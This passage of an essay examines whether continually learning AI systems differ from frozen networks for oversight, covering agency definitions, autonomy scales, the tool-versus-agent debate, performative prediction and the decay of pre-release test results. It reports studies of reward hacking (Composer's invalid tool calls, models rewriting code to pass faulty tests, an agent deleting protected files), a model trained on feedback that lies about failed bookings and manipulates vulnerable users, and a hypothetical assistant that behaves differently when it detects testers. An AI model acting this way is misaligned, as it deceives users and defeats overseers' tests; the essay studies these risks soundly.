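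The same function can describe initiative. The textbook's simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. Doing nothing is an output like the other three. An always-on assistant can likewise receive a clock tick every minute and output "do nothing" for nearly every tick. If it opens the user's inbox at three in the morning without a request from anyone, it is still responding to an input, the 3:00 tick, to which F assigns a different output.

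The reduction requires a fixed update rule. A system can still rewrite its own learning code, because that code can be part of z as long as something unchanging runs it. People who intervene are harder to include. When Cursor's staff changed Composer's reward, they changed U from outside the system. A theorist could treat the staff as part of the system, but F would then have to describe the company as well as its software.

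### The size of the table

Anyone could in principle write F as a table, with one row for each possible history. Suppose a system receives one of 1,000 possible observations at each step. If it is frozen and treats each observation separately, the table has 1,000 rows and a tester can check them all. If its output can depend on the last 20 observations, the table has 1,000²⁰ rows, or 10⁶⁰. A tester who had checked a billion rows a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. If the system also chooses its actions partly at random, the tester has to try each row many times.

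Realistic cases need even larger tables. According to a lecture from Drake University, a full table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson discusses a table for conversation. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with the other person's next reply. It would be finite, but far too large for the observable universe. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks a computer could never pass for a person has to argue about the resources it would need, because the table shows that a suitable function exists. Likewise, overseers can know that F exists without knowing how much testing it would take to predict what F does.

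This is a large practical difference, but it doesn't separate learning systems from frozen ones. A frozen language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens, so testers try only a sample, as they would with a learning system. They can reset a frozen model after every question, so a thousand questions give a thousand separate results. With a system that learns for 90 days, one sample is a 90-day history, and what the system reads in the second month may depend on what it did in the first. The amount of testing work rises gradually with how long earlier events still matter. A chatbot that forgets everything after an hour is somewhere in between.

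### Where the agent ends

The reduction shows that one description fits every system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make the stronger claim that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and examine four properties that an earlier account requires of an agent: having a boundary, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and being adaptive.

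The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity. Similarly, in a learning program built on a neural network, an analyst can draw the boundary around the entire network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, treating everything earlier as a sense organ. Which policy counts as optimal can depend on this choice.

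A system is the source of its actions only if it at least partly produces them itself. A bird flapping its wings does this, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Kenton and colleagues' causal test is one way to make this condition precise, but their paper says the result depends on which variables are in the causal model. The same system can count as an agent under one reasonable set of variables and not under another.

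Goals are even less definite, because an observer can attribute one to anything that has outputs. A thermostat stuck at 20°C behaves as if its goal were to set the room to 20°C, and an observer could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, faces a mathematical version of this problem. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. To rule out such answers, researchers add a principle to the frame, such as a preference for simple explanations or Daniel Dennett's suggestion that people attribute goals where doing so helps them predict and explain.

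Whether a policy is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A policy that always goes left in one situation and right in another adapts if a change in its actions between situations counts, but not if it has to change what it does in the same situation.

The coding assistant with stored memory shows why this matters for oversight. If the boundary is drawn around the network alone, only the input changes in 90 days, but if it includes the notes file, the system has learned. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post about memory in language models, takes the first view when it calls saved memories "functionally the same" as the summaries a model writes at the end of its context window. The post also reports that Claude ignored an irrelevant saved note about an apple, while the model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. Two networks can therefore use the same memory very differently, and someone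 auditing the notes file would need to know which network reads it.

Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and give no formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, which is what an overseer most needs to know. But some answers can still be better than others, even if they all depend on a frame. A car's speed also depends on a frame, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. A regulator could similarly specify that "the system" includes its stored memory and its scheduler.

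### An attempt at a frame-free line

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They also object to inferring agency from behaviour, since very different mechanisms can behave alike. They sort systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to inputs and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states, so past inputs can affect their responses, but they combine past and present by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes that rule. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to that class isn't enough.

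This is an attractive line for anyone who wants to separate frozen networks from learning ones, but the reduction weakens it. In Class II, the response at time t is

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t),

where I is the input, ε is random error and T is a transformation that never changes. In Class III, T has parameters that change with experience. An analyst who counts those parameters as part of the internal state gets back a system that follows a fixed rule, U. Whether a network that updates its weights belongs to Class II or Class III therefore depends on whether its weights count as memory or as part of the rule. Even the thermostat seems to move. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. Perhaps the second kind takes account of whether the heating is already running, but then the class depends on how much detail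 the model of the thermostat includes.

They could answer that engineers don't choose freely between these descriptions, because weights and saved notes are stored in different places and different programs change them. That is a good reason to prefer one description when working on a particular machine, but it doesn't provide a definition that is independent of the description chosen.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that if a system needs an outside agent to define its boundary, that agent needs another agent to define its boundary, and so on forever. The paper instead looks for a mechanism inside the system that initiates its actions. The regress is a serious problem for a theory of how agency arises in nature, but much less of one for oversight, because a company or regulator is already outside the system and has a purpose in drawing the boundary.

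### Never ceasing to learn

Abel and colleagues (2023) make the dependence on a frame part of a formal definition. They start with a set of simpler agents, called a basis, such as all the policies that a particular neural network could compute under different settings of its weights. A learning rule uses the history so far to select which member of the basis acts next. They prove that any agent can be described as switching among the members of some basis, and that infinitely many bases allow such a description.

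An agent is a continual learner in a given environment, relative to a given basis, if two conditions hold:

1. Some learning rule over the basis reproduces the agent's behaviour.
2. No possible history leads the agent to settle permanently on one member of the basis.

A continual reinforcement learning problem is one where all the best available agents are continual learners in this sense. The paper's example is a world with ten grid puzzles and a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching puzzles at each step, with no signal to the player. Two programs played it using Q-learning, the method behind the two-room game. One always moved its estimates a tenth of the way toward each corrected value. The other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped learning. Averaged over 250 runs, the program that kept learning earned more reward, as expected in a world where no fixed policy stays best for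 long.

Under this definition, whether an agent is a continual learner depends on the choice of basis. If the basis consists of all policies that respond only to the current session, an assistant that adds useful notes forever is a continual learner, because each new note changes how it responds to the same session. If the basis consists of all policies that respond to the session and the notes file together, the assistant is already in the basis, so it has nothing to search for and is not a continual learner.

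Abel and colleagues argue that this doesn't make their definition empty. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning will need some reference object of this kind. In practice, they add, the available computing power and the design of the network suggest an obvious choice of basis. They also prove that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever settle on a member of the basis. An overseer can still be sure about particular designs, for instance by fixing the weights and erasing the notes.

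### Dimensions and levels

Other writers try to grade the many ways in which agents differ. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so a system with limited control over physical objects can score as high as one with more control that acts only through people. Goal complexity reflects how far a system can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They score four systems as follows.

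| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The systems in the table can't be ranked in a single order. ChatGPT-3.5, which only answers messages, scores higher than AlphaGo on everything except autonomy. Claude with tools scores one point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on each of three dimensions, as expected if chatbots and agents differ in degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would match oversight to the scores. A system with an autonomy score of 1 might need only periodic review, while one with a score of 4 might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

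The scores are judgments, and numbering the levels does not prove that the differences between them are gradual. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write of "qualitatively different" agents, and of "phase shifts" when a developer adds memory or reasoning. They say that an entity that scores zero for goal complexity is not an agent. Their dimensions also leave out learning during use, except that memory can raise the complexity of the goals a system can pursue. A car with fixed software can therefore score much higher than a program that retrains itself every night.

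Many other scales cover autonomy alone. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) puts agents on a "sliding scale" on which people give up more control at each level. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous, with several dimensions, including how far a system directs itself and where people use it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The user is an operator at the first level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. In the paper's example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At the first level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the third, the agent writes the plan and asks the user for feedback as it works. The model,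 tools and computer are the same at every level, so the level is the developer's choice. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on what a system can do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. Because the paper defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, its levels are a rather awkward fit for a system that starts its own work.

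*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation allows it to do, and accepts that some organisations will want a different number of levels. It says systems at its second level of capability may qualify as agents, while those at the third are "unequivocally" agents. So a scale can have clear cases at both ends without a sharp boundary between them.

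The same level can mean different things on different scales, several of which *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares. On the scale for self-driving vehicles, level 4 means that the car handles its own failures. On a scale of human oversight, it means that the AI acts first and informs people afterwards, and on a scale from the evaluation group METR, it means that the AI can do day-long tasks. A system could easily reach level 4 on one scale and not on the others. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks of capability, but Feng and colleagues wanted to measure the two separately.

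Continual learning is closer to a yes-or-no property than autonomy is, because experience either leaves a lasting change in a deployed system or it doesn't. But systems still differ by degrees in how often they update, how much they learn from a few examples and how much they forget as they learn. Even lasting change has borderline cases, such as a session that stays open for months before someone deletes it. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, which makes the step from a long conversation to a saved note look small.

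### A model plus ordinary software

The practical version of this argument may matter more to an agent's supervisors than the formal one. An agent is a model plus ordinary software, and organisations already know a lot about supervising software. They can limit which files a program may open, log what it does and audit the logs. If an agent can read an email account but has no permission to send from it, changes to the agent's notes or weights don't remove that restriction. These access limits don't require predicting the agent's behaviour, which is the hard part of overseeing a system that keeps learning.

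*AgentFlow* (2026) gives an example of such a program. It defines a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email. The research agent can hand its task to the operations agent, and the two share a memory. One setting requires approval for every email. An auditor can find all of this by reading about 25 lines of code, without knowing anything about the model's weights.

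However, the usual tools for analysing programs would miss some of it. They trace which function calls which and where each variable's value goes. In this program, the handover and the shared memory are settings that a framework interprets, so they don't appear as ordinary calls. An analyst could overlook how text from a web page reaches the agent that sends email. *AgentFlow* builds a graph that includes these connections. A programmer would recognise this new tool as an extension of existing ones.

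The code also shows only what the agent can do, not which of the permitted emails the model will propose or whether a tired person will approve a bad one. The more useful an agent is, the more its owner has to permit, and the more its safety depends on the model's behaviour within those limits.

### Different methods for differences of degree

A difference of degree can be large enough to make a method useless. A tester can check a table with 1,000 rows but not one with 10⁶⁰, though the tables differ only in size. Researchers who study continual learning say that some of their own standard methods no longer suit it. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, want to replace four of them, including the search for an optimal policy and benchmarks divided into episodes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan,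 2024) criticises treating learning as finding a solution rather than as continual adaptation. According to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a conference on lifelong learning, many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. Bowling and Abel also worked on the frame-dependence paper, so one can deny that agency has a frame-free definition and still want different methods for systems that keep learning.

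"Different in kind" can mean something more specific than "needs a new method", a definition that would leave the two sides little to argue about. Some methods become less accurate or need more resources as a system gets more complicated. The phrase can be kept for methods that fail because they rely on an assumption that is true of one system and false of another. For example, pre-release tests assume that the system's state resets. A single saved note makes that assumption false, even if the note records only that the user likes short comments.

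In this sense the difference in kind is real, but it depends on the method of oversight. An assistant that saves notes differs in kind from a frozen one for a tester who relies on the system's state resetting, but the two may hardly differ for an administrator who controls which files each can open. A trivial note and a month of retraining both break the tester's assumption, so knowing that the assumption fails is not enough to judge how much a system's behaviour is likely to have changed.

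## The case that input-output networks turn into agents anyway

The third position is that a frozen network that only answers questions may be easier to oversee than an agent, but overseers can't count on it staying that way. An assistant usually becomes more useful with every permission its administrator grants, so there is steady pressure to grant more. People will put the network in a loop because agents are worth more to them. Even without a loop, the network can change the world its inputs come from, because people act on its outputs.

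### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

Karnofsky's tool leaves a person to carry out the plan, and that person can become the slowest part of the process. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step can't save more time than that step takes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make those decisions more than twice as fast.

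The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to prepare an insurance claim and an employee takes another ten to check it. Dropping the check would make the process twice as fast. If a later AI prepares the claim in one minute, the process still takes 11 minutes with the check, and dropping it would make the process 11 times faster.

The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also thinks advice is only a substitute for what users want. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to get to the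 destination, preferably without having to drive.

Karnofsky expected tools to be the default because nearly all the software he knew displayed its results for a person to use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in 2012 that people mainly notice the software that interacts with them. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without a user's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. In Yudkowsky's view, programmers make software wait for human advice only when the advice is worth the delay, which it usually isn't.

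### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be better than tools at the tools' job of working things out. A system that can choose its data, its computation and its software tools can learn more from the same effort. Suppose a pump fails above some pressure between 0 and 1,000 units, and each test shows only whether it fails at one pressure. Finding the limit to within one unit would take on the order of a thousand tests at random pressures, but only about ten if a program always tests the middle of the remaining range.

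Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels. Networks with attention, which concentrates on the relevant parts of an input, do better than networks without it. Some networks control how long they compute, and some training programs select which examples to train on next. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that were not in its data from human games.

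But many of these "actions" have little to do with oversight. A network with attention is still a fixed function, and weighting some words more than others does not act on the outside world. AlphaGo's self-play took place in a simulated game, and its developers could have frozen the result and used it only to suggest moves. The argument is more worrying for a system that needs new information from the real world, because it may have to run an experiment, query a service or buy a data set. Karnofsky answered that a tool could ask a person to do these things, but that brings back the delay.

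Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except give its answer, so every policy open to a tool is open to an agent too. If T is the set of policies open to the tool, A is the larger set open to the agent, and J(π) is the score that a policy π earns, then

max J(π) over A ≥ max J(π) over T.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best policy in each set, and training may not find the best one. Gwern states two assumptions that would solve this problem. The agent needs enough data to learn where acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. A program that experiments with a shop's prices loses money on the bad ones, and if the shop closes in a week, the program may not have time to earn that money back. The "≥" sign also allows a tie, and Gwern grants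 that a reader could accept the proof and still think tools and agents are equally intelligent.

The proof also doesn't account for harms that J leaves out. Composer earned a better score by making invalid tool calls, and a larger set of policies can contain more such tricks. So the proof gives a reason to expect people who look only at the score to prefer agents, but it doesn't show that choosing agents will make those people better off.

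### Yudkowsky's doubts about a safe tool

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from 2023, summarizes Yudkowsky's reply as two main points, that tool AI is harder to build than it sounds and that it isn't obviously how people should or will develop AI with general abilities.

On the first point, Yudkowsky argued that "show the user a plan" is hard to turn into mathematics. A general-purpose planner can't examine every possible plan, so it needs a search method, along with models of the world and the user. It also has to choose an explanation, and the programmer has to specify what makes one explanation better than another.

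Suppose the program selects explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is unavoidable and that its report is almost certainly right. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction was accurate. If the program selects explanations that lead to good outcomes, it may display a false one because believing it will lead the user to act in the right way. In both cases the program only displays text, but its programmers gave it a criterion that depends on how the user will react.

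Review may not catch this. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move, the full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations, too many for a person to check. A biologist might likewise have no way to check a claim that some DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Even so, Yudkowsky wanted AI safety specialists to work on tools as well as agents, and he acknowledged that a tool might turn out to be the best design.

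A system that understands a request can still have an incentive to influence the person who made it, and even predictors much simpler than ChatGPT can have one. Language models have made another part of this worry, that a system will misinterpret requests, look less pressing. A commenter in the 2023 discussion pointed out that ChatGPT usually interprets requests with common sense, whereas in older arguments a robot asked to fill a cauldron floods the room.

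### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) contrasts such self-fulfilling predictions with self-negating ones. If a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, the extra care that follows may prevent the readmission.

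Traffic forecasts can be self-negating too, because drivers avoid a road when they expect a jam. Suppose a journey would take 60 minutes if drivers ignored the forecast, and that each minute of predicted travel time keeps enough cars away to save half a minute:

actual time = 60 − 0.5 × forecast.

The operator starts with a forecast of 60, measures what happens, and retrains the model to predict the latest measurement.

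| Round | Forecast (minutes) | Actual time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 | 45 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 41.25 |
| 5 | 41.25 | 39.375 |

Each error is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts settle at 40 minutes, where the forecast and the actual time agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces would give the same model back. The model is now perfectly accurate, but it still shortens the journey by 20 minutes. An overseer who checked only its accuracy would miss this influence.

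Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces; β limits how abruptly its slope can change, and γ measures how strongly it curves upward around its lowest point. For squared error in the traffic example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. If each predicted minute saved a whole minute, the forecasts would alternate between 60 and 0 forever. In another of the paper's examples, outcomes flip abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold, and no stable model exists.

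Later work extends the theory to stronger feedback. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly shape outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when the model's influence is strong, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. He also shows how to use two updates to measure the feedback's strength. In the traffic example, the forecast fell by 30 and then rose by 15, so the feedback strength is 15/−30 = −0.5. The operator could then calculate the stable forecast, 60/1.5 = 40, without waiting for the rest of the table. This works only if the relationship between forecast and outcome is as simple as the formula assumes and stays the same between rounds.

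Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, has effects like these. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps and other services. When every driver followed the recommendations, they used 4% to 14% fewer road segments, depending on the city and the service. In heavy traffic, Google Maps cut emissions in Milan by around a fifth at full adoption, but in Rome it raised them by about 2% once enough drivers used it. The simulated services relied on typical traffic and couldn't react to jams they had caused, so real services might do better. The simulated effects came entirely from drivers following directions, since the services didn't start tasks or send commands.

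### When accuracy rewards influence

A stable forecast is the best response to the data it produces, but it isn't always the most accurate forecast a developer could release. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose odds depend on the forecast. To put numbers on their example, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a neutral forecast of 50%, and every ten points added to the forecast add two points to the true chance. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which matches the true chance. A forecast of about 83% raises the true chance to only 77%, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. The exaggerated forecast moves the odds further from 50–50, which makes the coin easier to predict and more than offsets the error in the forecast.

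Ordinary retraining doesn't lead to the 83% forecast, because each round takes the latest data as given. But a developer who released several forecasters and kept whichever was most accurate in use would favor one that forecast 83%. The Scientist AI proposal tries to keep this incentive out of training.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the effect of this kind of selection using population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The individual learners had no incentive to improve future results, so any behaviour that helped only later would have to come from the selection.

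In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A learner that optimises only for the current reward should defect, and without selection nearly all learners did. With selection and large populations, many cooperated, because selection had favoured learners whose earlier moves had improved their current situation.

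Even without selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero failed this test in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous move too, which made the reward higher. Its estimate of the reward for cooperating therefore included a benefit that came from the previous move. Setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee that a system will ignore later consequences.

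Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. A small network chose which type of article to show each visitor. Each article increased the visitor's interest in its topic, and visitors who liked what they saw came back more often. With selection, the network became accurate sooner, and the audience and its interests changed faster. The simulation guaranteed some change, so the finding is that selection increased it, though among less accurate networks selection reduced it. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's influence benefited another learner, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

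These were toy systems, but companies also select models by how well they do in use. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two frozen models that write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the better model more often writes an excellent one, which encourages users to bring it harder requests. It succeeds on 70% of these, while the other model would succeed on 30%. In the second round, the better model receives mostly hard requests and succeeds on 72% of all its requests, while the worse one receives mostly routine requests and succeeds on 83%. A company that looked only at the overall success rate would keep the worse model. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a company could reward a model for steering people towards easy requests.

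Training directly on users' reactions can have a more harmful result. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, since users couldn't see the error messages. In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user seemed likely to approve. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. The therapy conversations ended after one reply, so the model learned this without planning several steps ahead. The simulated users came with descriptions that hinted at how gullible they were, which probably made the vulnerable ones easier to identify than in real life.

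There is also field evidence that ranking software can have lasting effects on people. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to. The experiment doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to change opinions in order to improve its score, but it does mean that overseers may not be able to undo a system's effects on its users by switching it off.

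### Feedback loops around a fixed network

A network with fixed weights can also pursue a score if software shows it the results of its last attempt. In 2024, Pan and colleagues called the harmful version of this in-context reward hacking. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 rewrote tweets to get more engagement and the tweets became more toxic, while an agent built on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to finish its task.

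Wan and colleagues ran similar tests on four models. Toxicity rose over successive rewrites in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 76% with GPT-4, 69% with Qwen2.5 and 85% with Llama 3.1. About half of runs would show a rise by chance, so the GPT-3.5 result means little by itself, but the other rates are much higher. In simulated tasks with tools, the models behaved unsafely in 22% to 33% of cases. Their remedy is to have the model list safety constraints before it starts, then generate and compare alternative answers. With GPT-4, this reduced the share of runs with rising toxicity to 37%.

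All four models were old by 2026, but *COBALT* (2026) found that newer ones still did something similar in programming tasks. When some test cases were wrong, the models often changed their code to pass them instead of doing what the task asked.

The model's weights do not change between the first attempt and the tenth. A developer who tests the network one question at a time could therefore miss the behaviour, and a customer could later produce it by writing a short loop.

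### The 2012 prediction and the products of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that people should by default picture general AI as a tool. Opinions differed when people revisited this in 2023. One participant in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited him with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was turning out to be right because developers were rushing to turn these models into agents.

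Karnofsky was right for a while. The first ChatGPT displayed text and waited for a reply, and it was far more general than earlier game-playing agents. It got most of its ability from predicting human writing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system must act to become intelligent. But Gwern had also argued that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn something complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Language models were first trained to predict text and later trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks, which roughly matches that argument.

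By late 2026, companies were clearly moving toward agents, with always-on assistants and scheduled agents on sale. These launches don't show how much of AI use agents account for, and people still made heavy use of simpler products such as Cursor's Tab. But Gwern's forecast has held up better as a prediction of where the leading companies would put their effort.

Karnofsky's technical claim has also held up fairly well. The usual agent loop separates choosing an action from executing it, so the software can hold any step until a person approves it. Companies could still build tools, but they had strong reasons to offer agents instead.

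### Predictors that stay predictors

Markets don't always favor agents in the way Gwern describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how some school districts in the United States predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) discusses a model that predicts long-term unemployment so that an agency can offer training to the people most at risk, and tests its methods on data from Germany's public employment service. The staff decide what to do with the scores, and a faster decision might be worth little when a training course lasts for months. Gwern also cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that AI tools for narrow tasks would outcompete agents economically despite the agents' advantages.

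Predictions also vary in how much they influence the outcomes they predict. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback loops are less common in weather forecasting than in product recommendation or medical diagnosis. A storm forecast may lead people to evacuate a town, but it doesn't affect the storm.

A reviewer can be worth the delay when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a check costs $5 and prevents a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss. It prevents $100 of losses on average, so a company that bears the loss will keep it. If the loss falls on somebody else, the company saves $5 by dropping the check, and only a rule or the threat of a lawsuit will stop it. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. A rule can withstand such pressure for a long time. Regulators still require airlines to carry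 human pilots, for example, although Gwern doubts that the pilots still make flights safer.

Such a rule is easier to enforce for a narrow predictor than for a general one. If someone puts a hospital's readmission model in a loop, it will only produce more readmission scores. A general language model in the same loop can write commands, read the results and try again, and anyone with access to its outputs can write the loop. A hospital can therefore prevent its model from becoming part of an agent by controlling its own software, but the supplier of a general model would have to control what all its customers build.

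## Whether tests before release still describe a system that keeps learning

The three positions have different implications for pre-release tests once a system starts learning. If learning systems differ in kind from input-output networks, an old test result may be a nearly useless guide to the current system. If they differ in degree, the result becomes less accurate at a rate testers can estimate and correct for. On the third view, the result was of limited use from the start, because customers put the tested network inside software the testers never saw.

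### The system tested and the system used

Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how a government institute tests a new model. The developer hands over a model M, the institute tests it and writes a report, and the developer then releases M or holds it back. This works because people use the same M that the institute tested. If the model learns from its users, they will be using M′, then M″, while the report still describes M.

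Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known software flaws, and writes secure code by default. Its weights then change for six months in response to its users. As described earlier, learning from honest users could make CodeBot better at exploiting flaws and less likely to refuse. It could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers tend to ask, and become more cautious when it sees them. Its test results could then stay the same while its behaviour with ordinary users got worse.

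More frequent testing would catch the first two kinds of drift but not the third. It could make the third worse, because a model that learns from every conversation also learns from the tests. Testers can avoid this by switching off learning in a copy of the system and testing the copy, though the copy may already have learned from users what a test looks like.

Barez adds that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore erase its tendency to refuse harmful requests, just as it can erase its knowledge of a programming language.

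These are thought experiments, and Barez doesn't estimate how long a test result would stay valid. He suggests that regulators could set "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the tested version and require new tests if it moved further. He gives no formula for such a bound, but a simple one is easy to work out.

### How a small drift adds up

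Suppose testers give a system 3,000 tasks, picked at random from the kinds of task users will bring, and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

The system then starts to learn. Suppose the developer can guarantee that no update shifts the system's output distribution by more than 0.01%, on average over the same tasks. This means that the probability of any given kind of output, including failures, can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points per update. If f₀ is the bound from the original test and δ is the largest possible shift, the failure rate after n updates satisfies

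fₙ ≤ f₀ + nδ.

| Updates since the test | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% |

At Composer's pace of one update about every five hours, a system would reach 100 updates in three weeks and 1,000 in seven months.

The bound is for the worst case, in which every update moves the system towards failure. Updates in random directions would mostly cancel out. But a system that learns from user satisfaction may be pushed the same way thousands of times, as CodeBot is when people object to its refusals.

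So far the calculation supports the view that the difference is one of degree. The test result loses accuracy at a known rate, and another 3,000 tasks without a failure bring the bound back to 0.1%. Retesting is practical for one model that everyone shares, but if a million users each have a system with its own memory, one round of these tests would take three billion tasks.

The calculation also needs a guarantee that developers don't currently have. Barez notes that researchers have no mature method for bounding drift.

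### When the system chooses what it reads

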